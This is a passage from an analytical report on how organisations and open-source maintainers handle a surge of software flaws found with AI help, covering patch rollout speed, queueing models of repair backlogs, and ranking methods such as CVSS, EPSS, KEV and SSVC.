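Microsoft's advice suggests how fast organisations could install patches if only technical limits slowed them down. Its Autopatch service updates groups of machines in turn, so that a bad update shows up on a few test machines before it reaches everyone. *Patching under AI pressure* (myITforum, 2026) describes an example from Microsoft's documentation in which the last group gets the update after two days and has at most three more days to install it. All the machines would therefore have the update within five days if they were switched on and nothing went wrong.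 But Microsoft found that fewer than half of the business devices it sampled had installed an update after 14 days.

So organisations could probably patch ordinary office computers much faster than they do, but this would mean less testing, more restarts and a higher risk of outages. Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's study, remarked that it is very easy to ask why people can't "just patch faster", according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Part of the answer is that many could, but have so far preferred to avoid the extra disruption and risk.

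### One update, hundreds of flaws

A more basic objection is that the number of flaws is a poor measure of the work of patching. Microsoft's November 2026 release fixed about 1,093 CVEs, whereas a typical November release used to fix dozens. But Windows updates are cumulative, so an administrator installs all the fixes to date as one package. myITforum therefore advises administrators to prioritise devices rather than individual fixes. If the work is mostly testing an update, installing it and restarting the machine, an update that fixes ten times as many flaws might take hardly any more work.

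In the Cyentia study, the median time to close a flaw was 37 days for Microsoft products and about 550 to 580 days for products from Oracle, HP and IBM. The Cyentia Institute took this as strong evidence for scheduled releases and automatic distribution. Bundling several fixes into one update also helps to explain why closures in the Qualys data nearly kept pace with the number of instances. When one update fixes five KEV flaws instead of three, the organisation closes two-thirds more instances with the same restart.

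How much bundling helps depends on how many flaws each product already had. Suppose that every product gets at most one update a month, and that flaws turn up at random, with an average of m per product. The chance that a product needs an update in a given month is then 1 − e^(−m). Doubling the number of flaws has very different effects on different products:

| Average flaws per product per month | Months with an update, before | Months with an update, after doubling | Extra updates |
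|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 90% |
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 37% |
| 5 | 99% | nearly 100% | under 1% |

A product like Windows is far beyond the bottom row. Its users already install an update every month, and more flaws won't add to that unless Microsoft issues emergency fixes. A small program that used to need a security update once a year is near the top row, and will need almost twice as many updates if twice as many flaws are found. Organisations run many such programs. myITforum describes Windows and Microsoft's office software as relatively easy to update and other companies' applications as hard, and says administrators often have to buy a separate service that packages the updates for those applications.

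Larger updates can also take more work to test. If each fix had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something a company depends on, an update with 100 fixes would cause a problem about 1% of the time, and one with 1,000 fixes about 10% of the time. These odds are invented, and some fixes are much riskier than others, but the risk rises with the number of fixes unless vendors test each one better. A company that finds a problem in a cumulative update usually can't leave out the fix that caused it. It has to either accept the damage or hold back the whole update, which leaves every flaw it fixes open.

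How fast organisations patch seems to depend more on the type of machine than on the number of flaws or instances. Qualys looked closely at 52 flaws that attackers had exploited. It chose them because the dates of the first attacks were known, so they are probably better known than most. On office computers and similar devices, the median time to close a flaw was consistently under 14 days, even when a single flaw had more than 12 million instances. It was 125 days for a flaw in WebLogic, which companies use to run business applications, and 232 days for one in the software that runs Cisco's network equipment. Qualys attributes the difference to maintenance schedules, the cost of downtime and updates that someone has to install by hand.

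The objection therefore holds for office computers, where a surge of flaws arrives in updates that people were going to install anyway. It is much weaker for servers and network equipment, where each additional update can mean negotiating another interruption. It is also weaker for the open-source software in which Anthropic has been searching for flaws. The 629 patches known by November average less than one per project that had received reports, or roughly 0.13 per project per month over about seven months, close to the top row of the table. Unless a vendor collects those patches into a larger update, organisations that run the software must install many of them one at a time.

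## What repair records show when modelled as a queue

Totals such as Anthropic's and Qualys's show how much work people finished, but not how the backlog rose and fell. To track the backlog, researchers need to know when each flaw was reported and when it was fixed. Yun and colleagues took both dates from ARVO, a public dataset of flaws in open-source software, and fitted a queueing model to them.

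### Rebuilding a backlog from dates

The version of ARVO they used lists 4,410 flaws in 260 projects, from December 2016 to May 2024. All came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them malformed input until they crash. Adding one to a running count on each report date and subtracting one on each repair date gives the number of open flaws, which averaged about 220. Since about 1.6 flaws arrived each day, Little's law implies that the average flaw stayed open for about 134 days.

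OSS-Fuzz has already put these projects through a smaller version of the AI surge. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) traced about 8,000 of its bugs to the code changes that caused them and found that 47% were older than the project's first OSS-Fuzz report. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) found that discoveries often came in bursts between quieter periods. But an OSS-Fuzz report usually includes an input that reproduces the crash, and the service later checks whether the repair worked, so maintainers avoid much of the triage that takes up so much time at curl.

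ARVO also leaves out flaws that nobody fixed, because Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2024) include a flaw only if they can make the old version crash and confirm that a later version doesn't. In Ding and Le Goues's broader sample, 22% of bugs had no verified fix, and half of those had been open for more than 437 days. Some of OSS-Fuzz's repair dates are also wrong. The service recorded one flaw as fixed by an edit to a README file, nearly two years before the real repair. Mei and colleagues found more than 300 others that it had marked as fixed even though the newest version still crashed.

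The dataset covers only crash-causing flaws in C and C++ programs, so a logic error like the one in wolfSSL's certificate check would not normally appear. It also ends almost two years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### Fitting the model

The model has *m* workers who repair flaws in parallel and share a total capacity of *b*, so each works at rate *b*/*m*. Repair times and the gaps between arrivals can follow any distribution, unlike in the M/M/1 queue, where both must be memoryless.

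No single steady queue fits the record, because the backlog spent long periods at very different levels. Yun and colleagues fitted ten overlapping bell curves to the share of time it spent at each level. Adding more curves barely improved the fit. They then looked for stretches of weeks that matched each curve. For each stretch, they simulated queues with different values of *m* and *b*, using gaps and repair times drawn from the records, and kept the values that fitted best.

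The paper measures overall fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The fitted model scored 0.107. If the paper uses natural logarithms, the probability the model gives to a backlog level is, on a geometric average, about 90% of the share of time the real backlog spent there. A simulation that resampled the recorded gaps and repair times, without fitting smooth curves to them, scored 0.106, so using the curves made the fit almost no worse.

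This is weaker evidence for the queueing model than it may seem. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) applied nearly the same method to ARVO and also reported a score of 0.060 for the ten bell curves alone, so a description with no workers, arrivals or repairs fits better than the queue. The score also ignores the order of events, so it can't distinguish a backlog that peaked in 2018 from one with the same distribution that peaked in 2023. And the researchers compared the model with the same record they fitted it to, which doesn't test whether it can predict the next period.

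The estimated number of workers stayed between about 221 and 250 while capacity varied ninefold. Nobody knows how many people worked on these flaws. The estimate is close to the average backlog of 220, so it may mostly reflect the number of open flaws.

### Estimating staff from timestamps

Etcibasi and colleagues checked the method against real staffing at a large logistics firm. They had the dates its security tickets were opened and resolved, and compared their estimates with the firm's own records.

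| Period | Staff, recorded | Staff, estimated | Tickets resolved per day, recorded | Tickets resolved per day, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to October 2019 | 120 | 129 | 33.1 | 33.7 |
| October 2019 to April 2020 | 106 | 107 | 23.6 | 32.9 |
| April 2020 to early 2025 | 103 | 107 | 15.4 | 13.9 |

The method's reported accuracy is 91–96%. Five of the six estimates are within 10% of the firm's records, but the estimate of output for the middle period is 39% too high. In those months the firm's output fell by more than a quarter and its staff moved to remote work, yet the estimate barely reflected the drop. A manager facing a surge would most need a reliable estimate during a disruption like this.

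The staff estimates may also be accurate because the firm had about as many open tickets as staff, which doesn't hold elsewhere. The model assumes that each person handles one ticket at a time, and it treats all the time from opening to resolution as work. Under those assumptions, the number of busy people equals the number of tickets in progress, by Little's law. For most of the time after April 2020 the firm had about 100 open tickets and 103 staff, so counting open tickets would have given as good an estimate. For a volunteer with 50 open reports, either method would wrongly estimate a staff of about 50.

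The output figures don't measure capacity either. Between the first and last periods, staff numbers fell by 14% but tickets resolved per day fell by 53%, probably because fewer tickets arrived. The firm had resolved 33 tickets a day in 2019 with only slightly more staff, so it could probably have resolved well over 15 a day in the last period.

In 2025 the firm introduced more sensitive detection tools, and the number of open tickets climbed towards 500. This surge would have been a useful test of how much more the staff could do, but the researchers excluded it to concentrate on more typical periods. They also removed tickets that were still unresolved, which makes resolution look faster than it was.

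### A few very slow repairs

Yun and colleagues' main finding is that repair times are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are so long that they dominate the average. Ding and Le Goues found the same pattern: half of the bugs that developers fixed took less than 5.3 days, but about one in ten took more than 90. They call the distribution exponential, which would mean that a bug's chance of being fixed on a given day doesn't depend on how long it has been open. But an exponential distribution with that median would put only about one bug in 130,000 beyond 90 days.

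The slow repairs probably don't involve months of work. The median patch in ARVO adds six lines and removes two. Keller and colleagues found that developers wrote a fix within a median of two days. Ding and Le Goues measured the time until OSS-Fuzz confirmed the repair, which was more than twice as long. Keller and colleagues suggest that the difference may be delay in merging the fix. Some bugs stay open because nobody can reproduce them reliably. Developers had left 86% of the bugs with this problem unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. So in many cases the delay comes from waiting, uncertainty or a decision that the bug isn't worth fixing.

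Heavy tails give a backlog a long memory. Yun and colleagues prove this for a queue in which flaws arrive at random at a rate λ and there are always enough workers to start on each one at once. In that model, the covariance between the backlog now and the backlog *h* weeks later is:

covariance = λ × ∫ P(repair takes longer than s) ds, for s from h to infinity

The right-hand side is also the expected number of flaws open now that will still be open *h* weeks later. These flaws are the only link between the current backlog and the backlog *h* weeks later, so a shock affects the backlog for as long as some of the flaws it added remain open.

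Suppose the chance that a repair takes longer than *t* falls in proportion to t^(−α) when *t* is large. If α is between 1 and 2, repair times have a finite average but infinite variance. The covariance then falls in proportion to h^(−(α − 1)), so slowly that its sum over all future weeks is infinite. This is called long-range dependence. Yun and colleagues report exponents between 2 and 3 for the repair data. If they measured the exponent of the density, the relative frequency of repairs that take about *t*, the data satisfy the condition, because that exponent is α + 1. If they measured α itself, the proof would not apply.

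For example, suppose repair times follow a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, with an average of ten weeks and an α of 1.5. About 30% of the flaws open today will still be open in a year, and 14% in five years. If repair times were memoryless with the same average, only 0.6% would remain after one year. The long memory also makes trends harder to measure. Halving the error in an estimate of the average backlog normally takes four times as much data, but here it takes sixteen times.

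The evidence for such an extreme tail is incomplete. For the first 64 weeks, the best fit to the repair times combined a gamma and an inverse Gaussian distribution. This fits much better than an exponential, but both parts eventually fall off exponentially, so it doesn't meet the proof's condition. Changes in conditions from one year to the next can also look like long memory, and the model needed ten separate periods to follow the record. In the data, some flaws do stay open far longer than a memoryless model predicts, which is enough to slow the end of a recovery.

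### How a backlog shrinks after a surge

*Using infinite server queues with partial information for occupancy prediction* (Sonenberg, Volodina and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar problem in the prisons of England and Wales, where a few very long stays affect the population for years. It uses a formula from *Control and recovery from rare congestion events in a large multi-server system* (Duffield and Whitt, 1997), in which the extra backlog at any later time is the original extra backlog multiplied by the share still unfinished.

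That share depends on how old the extra flaws are. If they all arrive at once, most will be easy ones that developers soon fix. But a backlog built up over years contains a higher proportion of flaws that are slow to fix, because developers have already fixed the quick ones. The table shows how long recovery takes in each case, again with an average repair time of ten weeks and α = 1.5.

| Share of the extra flaws repaired | Memoryless repairs, weeks | Heavy-tailed, all newly reported, weeks | Heavy-tailed, usual mix of ages, weeks |
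|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 15 |
| 90% | 23 | 18 | 495 |
| 99% | 46 | 103 | about 50,000 |

The power law can't continue indefinitely, because the last figure is more than 900 years and people will have retired the software long before then. But the middle column is a reasonable picture of a surge of newly reported flaws. The first 90% of repairs go faster than with memoryless repair times, and the last 1% takes more than twice as long. Early progress is therefore a poor guide to when a surge will be over. If 1,000 flaws arrived together, about 26 would still be open after a year, compared with five or six if repairs were memoryless.

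Duffield and Whitt conclude that whether a long tail of job durations slows recovery depends on how one defines recovery. *Mean-field Dynamics of Load-Balancing Networks with General Service Distributions* (2015) found faster recovery with heavier tails in systems that spread jobs over many servers. Most of the backlogged jobs were short, and the long ones occupied only a small fraction of the servers. Open-source projects can't share work as freely, but most of them could still recover quickly while a few stay badly behind.

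All the times in the table assume that someone can start on each flaw immediately. In a real surge, flaws would also wait for a free maintainer, as in the fluid model. Slow repairs would lengthen that wait only if they kept a maintainer busy.

### Moving effort to where it is needed

Yun and colleagues also report that a defender who adjusts the repair rate to the backlog could cut the number of open flaws by more than 90% on the same budget. They tested this by replaying the ARVO arrivals in a simulation. A program used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to set the repair rate every six minutes based on the number of open flaws, up to a fixed limit. With a limit of one repair per six minutes, the average backlog fell 94%, from 220 to 13.

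The test's budget is the total number of patches. But ARVO contains only flaws that somebody eventually patched, so a defender who repaired every flaw immediately would need the same number of patches as the real maintainers. Keeping the total the same therefore hardly limits how fast the program can work. One repair every six minutes is 240 a day, about 146 times the rate at which flaws arrived. By Little's law, a backlog of 13 means the average flaw stayed open for about 8 days instead of 134. The 94% mostly reflects the benefit of repairing flaws sooner, and the simulation doesn't show how maintainers could do that.

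A second test comes closer to a fixed budget. The researchers added up the repair rates they had estimated for the ten periods and let the program distribute the same total effort differently over time. The average backlog fell from 268 to 147, or 45%, and the level it exceeded 5% of the time fell from 772 to 379. However, the 268 figure comes from a simulation of the maintainers' behaviour. The actual average was 220, and the cut from that is about a third.

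Even a third would be valuable, but real teams have much less freedom than the program. It can move effort from a quiet year to a busy one, which volunteers can't. Companies can do this to some extent by postponing other work or hiring contractors. The model penalises the program for changing its repair rate, but the researchers chose the size of that penalty and did not measure the burden such changes put on a real team.

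The model also combines all 260 projects into a single queue, as if any developer could fix a bug in any project. Keller and colleagues report that in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, only a small subset of the more than 1,600 contributors regularly fixed the bugs that OSS-Fuzz found. Across all the projects, the developer who introduced a bug also fixed it 46% of the time, so developers evidently can fix each other's code within a project. But that is much easier than fixing code in an unfamiliar project. A company whose engineers share one codebase could come closer to the simulated result than a collection of volunteer projects.

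The program also gives every flaw equal priority, so it is rewarded for a shorter list even if the most dangerous flaws are still on it. ARVO does not record which flaws attackers used. Yun and colleagues report up to 55% fewer successful attacks in another simulation, but they assumed in it that attacks rise in proportion to the number of open flaws.

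## Which flaws to fix first

Attackers use only a small share of published flaws, so a team that can't repair everything may still prevent most attacks by repairing those first. Whether this works depends on how reordering repairs affects the queue, and on how well anyone can predict which flaws attackers will use.

### Moving the delay to other work

Doing urgent work first makes other work wait longer. Suppose a maintainer has a nine-day repair and a one-day repair. If the long repair goes first, the short one waits nine days, and if the short repair goes first, the long one waits one day. In both cases, the wait multiplied by the length of the waiting repair is nine. Leonard Kleinrock's conservation law, from the 1960s, extends this to any order of work, provided that nobody sits idle while a job is waiting or breaks off a repair halfway.

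The plain average wait can still change, and in the example it falls from 4.5 days to half a day when the short repair goes first. A team that always does its quickest repairs first will have a shorter list, but the hard flaws will wait longest, and some of those may be dangerous.

A formula that Alan Cobham published in 1954 gives the average wait for each class of work when urgent jobs go first:

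urgent wait = W₀/(1 − ρ₁)

other wait = W₀/((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the total utilisation, ρ₁ is the utilisation from urgent work alone, and W₀ is the average time left on the current repair when a new flaw arrives. Suppose a team can repair 100 flaws a week and receives 95, of which 10 are urgent. If arrivals and repair times are memoryless, W₀ is 0.0095 weeks. Without priorities, every flaw would wait 0.19 weeks on average before its repair starts. Repairing urgent flaws first cuts their average wait to about 0.011 weeks, one-eighteenth as long. The other flaws wait 0.21 weeks on average, only a ninth longer, because the added delay is spread across so many of them.

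Fixing urgent flaws first is even more useful in an overload. If 200 flaws arrive each week and 20 are urgent, the urgent ones wait about 0.0125 weeks. The remaining capacity covers only 80 of the other 180, so the backlog grows by 100 a week, as it would without priorities. In the earlier example of a ten-week surge, a flaw that arrived at the peak waited 10 weeks. If a tenth of the flaws are urgent and go first, an ordinary flaw arriving at the peak waits 11 weeks and an urgent one hardly waits at all.

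Fixing urgent flaws first works only if they take less than the team's full capacity and the team can recognise them when they arrive. A common rule is to treat every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more as urgent. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* points out that this can mean acting on more than half of all published flaws. With 200 arrivals a week, more than 100 would then be urgent, and the backlog of urgent flaws would grow without limit.

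### Four ways to rank a flaw

Besides CVSS scores and the KEV list, many organisations use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates each day the chance that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days. Anthropic has recommended it to teams preparing for large numbers of AI-found flaws. According to *FORGE* (2026), EPSS's inputs include the flaw's age, the software's vendor, the type of mistake and whether anyone has published exploit code (a program that attacks the flaw).

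Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a score. It uses a decision tree, in which the answers to a short series of questions about the flaw and the organisation's own systems lead to an action (*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, 2026).

| Method | What it gives | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Severity from 0 to 10 | Properties of the flaw | Thousands of flaws share the same score |
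| EPSS | Chance of exploitation within 30 days | Patterns in past attacks | Future attacks may differ |
| KEV | A list of flaws | Confirmed attacks | Attackers have already started |
| SSVC | A decision on how soon to act | Facts about the flaw and the machine | Someone has to find out those facts |

The US government now requires federal agencies to use something close to SSVC. Under a June 2026 directive, they must fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer low-risk ones (CISA, 2026). Each flaw's deadline depends on whether the machine is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack would give them partial or total control. Deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, though some flaws can wait for the machine's next major upgrade (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing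 Security Updates Based on Risk*).

Agencies have three days to fix a KEV flaw on an exposed machine if attackers can automate the attack or gain total control, according to SecurityWeek. The deadline can change if the agency takes the machine off the internet. These conditions keep the number of urgent cases small, since the same flaw may be urgent on one server but not on another. But each urgent case takes more work, because agencies must also check whether an intruder has already got in. Urgent flaws could therefore take up a far larger share of a team's capacity than their number suggests.

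KEV lists only 1,513 flaws, while a similar list kept by VulnCheck has 4,599, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). EPSS defines exploitation much more broadly, and *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that attackers exploit about 12,000 flaws every month under that definition. The same method can therefore score well or badly depending on which flaws the evaluator counts as exploited.

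### Coverage and efficiency

Coverage and efficiency measure how well a team chose which flaws to fix. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the team fixed, and efficiency is the share of fixed flaws that attackers exploited. Fixing everything gives perfect coverage but poor efficiency, while fixing only flaws already under attack does the reverse.

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 2* measured coverage and efficiency across more than 500 organisations in late 2018. The organisations had fixed 381 million of 544 million exploited vulnerability instances, a coverage of 70%, and about 1.7 billion instances that were not exploited. The study reports an efficiency of 16%, meaning the share of fixed instances that were exploited, but its counts give 18.3%.

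Both figures are close to what random picking would produce. About 16% of instances were exploited, so an organisation picking at random would have had an efficiency of about 16%. Organisations had fixed roughly 60% of everything, so random picking would also have given a coverage of about 60%. Their choices added about ten percentage points. They also didn't appear to fix the most severe flaws first, since between a third and a half of the instances at any given CVSS score were still open.

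The study's method can lower an organisation's efficiency score when a patch fixes several flaws at once, and about half of all patches fix two or more. If a patch fixes five flaws and attackers use one, the organisation scores 20% for a sensible decision. Efficiency rose noticeably when the Cyentia Institute adjusted for this in 12 organisations. However, like Volume 3, the study counted any flaw with public exploit code as exploited. Such code existed for 23% of published flaws, but researchers had seen attacks on only 2%, so efficiency against real attacks must have been much lower.

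Better methods existed in theory. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have given 53% coverage at 31% efficiency, while a prediction model achieved 62% coverage at 61% efficiency with half as many fixes. Kenna Security, which commissioned this study too, sold prioritisation software, so it had an interest in that result.

### What a better ranking is worth

Coverage, efficiency and capacity fit together in one equation:

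coverage = efficiency × flaws fixed / flaws exploited

Suppose 1,000 flaws arrive, attackers will exploit 50 of them, and the team can fix 100 in time. The team fixes 16 of the 50 at 16% efficiency and 40 of them at 40% efficiency.

| | Coverage at 16% efficiency | Coverage at 40% efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flaws, 50 exploited, 100 fixed | 32% | 80% |
| 2,000 flaws, 100 exploited, 100 fixed | 16% | 40% |
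| 2,000 flaws, 100 exploited, 200 fixed | 32% | 80% |

If the number of flaws and the number exploited both double, the same effort at the same efficiency covers half as large a share of the exploited flaws. The team could restore its coverage by doubling its capacity. Improving its ranking from 16% to 40% efficiency would raise coverage above its original level. A better ranking, if one exists, is probably cheaper than twice the staff.

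### The newest test of CVSS and EPSS

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested the rankings on recent flaws. They reconstructed the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication, so that later information couldn't affect the results. They then picked the top 5% by each score and counted how many of the flaws added to the KEV list over the next 180 days were among those picked.

| | Published 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
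|---|---|---|
| Flaws ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws picked by each method | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that later joined KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

Random picking would have caught about two of the 40 flaws in 2025, so both methods helped, and EPSS helped a good deal. But fewer than 1% of the flaws EPSS picked were added to KEV. The 2026 sample is too small to reverse the ranking of the two methods. If EPSS catches 40% of flaws on average, it will still catch three or fewer out of 11 about 30% of the time.

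CVSS did badly partly because it gives many of the top flaws the same score. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws scored exactly 9.8, but only 1,678 places remained. The researchers broke ties by publication date. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised CVSS's catch from 5 to 9, still well short of 16. A 9.8 cutoff also leaves out many flaws, including the SharePoint flaw that CISA told agencies to fix in three days, which scored 8.8.

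A flaw's CVSS score can depend on who assigned it. A week after publication, CVE-2025-68613 had a score of 9.9 from a provider other than the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), high enough for the CVSS list. By day 30 the NVD had rated it 8.8, and it dropped off the list. Meanwhile its EPSS score rose from 3.5% to 64%. CISA added it to KEV in March 2026.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that fewer than 20% of KEV flaws had ever had an EPSS score above 50% before CISA listed them, so defenders who wait for a high score may act too late. This apparent weakness matters less when EPSS is used for ranking, because a flaw with a 5% chance of exploitation can still be far more dangerous than most others on the list.

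Martinuz and Ceravolo's results also suggest how well EPSS would work with twice as many flaws. A team that could fix 10% of the 2025 flaws would have caught 20 of the 40. If the number of flaws doubled and the team's capacity didn't, it could fix only 5% and would catch about 16 of every 40. Coverage would fall only from 50% to 40%, because the team would drop the lower-ranked flaws on its list. This assumes that the additional flaws are like the earlier ones and that EPSS ranks them equally well.

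The same figures show that capacity alone achieves little here. A team that fixed 1,919 flaws, 48 times the 40 that later joined KEV, still missed most of those 40. Doubling its capacity would have caught four more. A team that knew in advance which flaws would join KEV could have caught all 40 by fixing only those.

The test leaves out the quickest attacks. CISA had already listed 92 of the 2025 flaws by day 30, more than twice as many as it added in the following 180 days, and a ranking at day 30 comes too late to help with those 92. When Martinuz and Ceravolo repeated the test at day 7, EPSS caught 23 of 60 flaws and CVSS caught 14.

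Both of Martinuz and Ceravolo's groups used version 4 of EPSS, and a newer version may do better. Empirical Security, which builds the model, released version 5 in June 2026. In the company's own test on data from May, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514, on a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025 and perfect ranking scores 1. The test used a broader definition of exploitation than KEV's.

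### When triage itself falls behind

All of this ranking depends on triage, which Faghani assumes gets worse in an overload. The formula for triage quality, Q, depends on L, the utilisation of the triage stage:

Q = 1/(1 + γ(L − 1)) when L is above 1, and Q = 1 otherwise

The constant γ sets how much overload lowers quality, Q. With γ = 1, Q falls to a half when twice as many flaws arrive as the triagers can handle, and to a quarter when four times as many arrive. Faghani divides the danger from unrepaired flaws by Q, so halving Q doubles the danger from the same backlog.

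In the earlier example, a team with 40% efficiency covers 80% of the exploited flaws. If efficiency falls in proportion to Q, then doubling the number of flaws and overloading triage twofold cuts efficiency to 20%, and the team covers only 20 of the 100 exploited flaws. Coverage falls by three-quarters when the workload doubles. The formula can't hold indefinitely, though, because it has quality falling towards zero, while even random picking would give an efficiency of 5% here.

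The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, is the best real case to compare with this formula. Its analysts "enrich" each CVE with details such as a severity score and a list of affected products, which other organisations use to decide what to fix.

The NVD has had a backlog since early 2024, according to NIST (2026). Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NVD analysts enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but 48,171 arrived, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). CVEs were therefore arriving about 1.15 times as fast as analysts enriched them before the AI surge began. The likely autumn rate of more than 15,000 CVEs a month is over four times the analysts' monthly average in 2025.

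On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It now gives priority to CVEs on the KEV list, in software that the federal government uses, and in critical software. It moved the older backlog to "Not Scheduled" and stopped routinely giving its own severity score to CVEs that already had one. Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that by August NIST was asking the public how to modernise the database for AI.

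This queue failed, but not quite as Faghani's formula describes. NIST had always enriched KEV flaws first, so they never joined the backlog. The quality of triage held up for the top class but dropped to nothing for many of the others. The difficulty is with dangerous flaws not yet on KEV. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 group, the NVD had supplied a score by day 30 for 15% of the flaws that later joined KEV and about 20% of the rest. Only 40 flaws in the group later joined KEV, so the difference means little, but there is no sign that analysts were reaching the dangerous ones sooner.

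Software vendors and other organisations filled much of the gap, supplying about three-fifths of all the scores that Martinuz and Ceravolo needed. The share of flaws with no usable CVSS score after 30 days fell from 18% in the 2025 group to 8% in early 2026, so basic scoring seems to have improved even while the NVD was falling behind. Those figures stop at the end of April, before the largest increases in CVEs.

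Some flaws don't reach the ranking stage. Empirical Security found that on 5 October 2026, at least 1,983 publicly disclosed flaws had a CVE number but no record in the official CVE list. Tools that read the list miss these flaws, even when a fix is available.

AI could take over some of the triage, but so far it tends to overrate the danger. *FORGE* cites an evaluation in which language models answered SSVC's questions, agreed poorly with experts and consistently gave answers that were too high. Anthropic's model similarly rated far more flaws high or critical than the maintainers did. Each flaw wrongly marked urgent delays work on the flaws that are urgent.

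### If AI makes attacks cheap

The case for ranking flaws depends on attackers ignoring most of them. Attackers may do this largely because writing an exploit used to take skilled people a long time. If AI makes exploits quick and easy to write, attackers could use many more flaws, and defenders who rely on scores trained on attackers' past behavior could fix the wrong ones first.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show attackers using a larger share of flaws. VulnCheck's estimate of the exploited share has stayed at about 1.4%, Cornelißen reports. Cisco Talos found that published CVEs rose 105% in a year while additions to KEV rose only 37%, according to Hinton. VulnCheck found that about 1% of AI-discovered flaws had been exploited by July, Poireault reported. When Microsoft released fixes for 1,415 flaws in October, attackers had already used only one of those flaws.

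These figures probably understate the eventual share. Attacks often come months after a flaw is published, so attackers have had little time to use the flaws published this autumn, a large part of the total. Microsoft's figure covers only attacks before the fix came out. KEV also lists only flaws with confirmed attacks, and some attacks go unnoticed.

The number of exploited flaws has still risen. If the share exploited stays at 1.4%, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws, and VulnCheck had counted 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 by mid-November. Woollacott reports that Google's researchers found exploitations had grown by almost 100%. If they were counting exploited flaws, that roughly matches VulnCheck's steady share. More flaws can reduce a team's coverage even if exploits get no easier to write. By the coverage equation, a team with fixed capacity and efficiency loses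 about a quarter of its coverage if exploited flaws rise by 37%, and half if they double.

A rising share would do something worse, because it would make ranking itself less useful. Suppose a team can fix 10% of all flaws in time:

| Share of flaws exploited | Coverage with perfect ranking | Coverage with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 100% | 10% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% |
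| 50% | 20% | 10% |

As long as attackers use only 1.4% of flaws, this team's main problem is recognising which ones. If that share rose above 10%, about seven times its present level, the team could not fix all the exploited flaws however well it ranked them, and only more capacity would help.

Scores could fail well before then. EPSS relies heavily on whether exploit code exists, but *FORGE* points out that it doesn't check whether the code works. AI has made that signal noisier. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. Peterson also reports that fake AI-written exploits were now common for prominent flaws. Submissions were most often rejected because they contained no exploit code. Empirical Security says version 5 is better at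 telling which published code matters.

EPSS's developers can also retrain it as attackers change, though about 15 months passed between versions 4 and 5. Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2026 group of flaws gives a first hint of how well an older model performs as attackers change, because the flaws were published before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but attackers had until late October to exploit them. The model caught three of 11, which is consistent with either no decline or a serious one.

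Attackers can read EPSS scores and the KEV list too. An attacker who can produce an exploit for almost any flaw would do well to choose the ones defenders have put off fixing, because those will stay open longest. A model trained on earlier attacks would keep giving those flaws low scores until enough organisations had been attacked for the next version to learn from.

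## When an unrepaired flaw becomes dangerous

Attackers can use only the flaws they know about, and much of the repair backlog is still secret. By November, 4,458 of Anthropic's reports to open-source projects had no known patch, but few people besides Anthropic, its reviewers and the maintainers had seen them. The risk that this backlog leads to harm depends on how long the flaws stay unrepaired and how attackers might learn of them in the meantime.

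### Four states of a flaw

| State | How attackers can learn of the flaw | What defenders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown to all | Finding it themselves | Search for it |
| Known only to defenders | Finding it themselves, or through a leak | Write the patch |
| Public without a patch | Reading about it | Switch off the feature or isolate the machine while they finish the patch |
| Patched but not installed | Studying the patch | Install it |

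When disclosure goes well, the vendor announces a flaw and releases its patch at the same time. A leak or a missed disclosure deadline can make the flaw public before a patch is ready. The repair backlog includes both secret and public flaws, and the public ones are far more dangerous, so the total is a poor measure of danger.

Attackers sometimes find a flaw before any defender does. Extra repair capacity can't help until a defender also finds the flaw or notices an attack.

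### How often attackers find the same flaw

Rediscovery means finding a flaw that somebody else already knows about. In 2017, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined a collection of secret exploits and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate discoveries in public bug records and estimated a rate of roughly 15 to 20% a year. The different samples may explain much of the gap. Many people search popular browsers for bugs, whereas somebody who keeps an exploit secret has reason to choose a flaw that others are unlikely to find. Both studies predate AI systems that can search code well.

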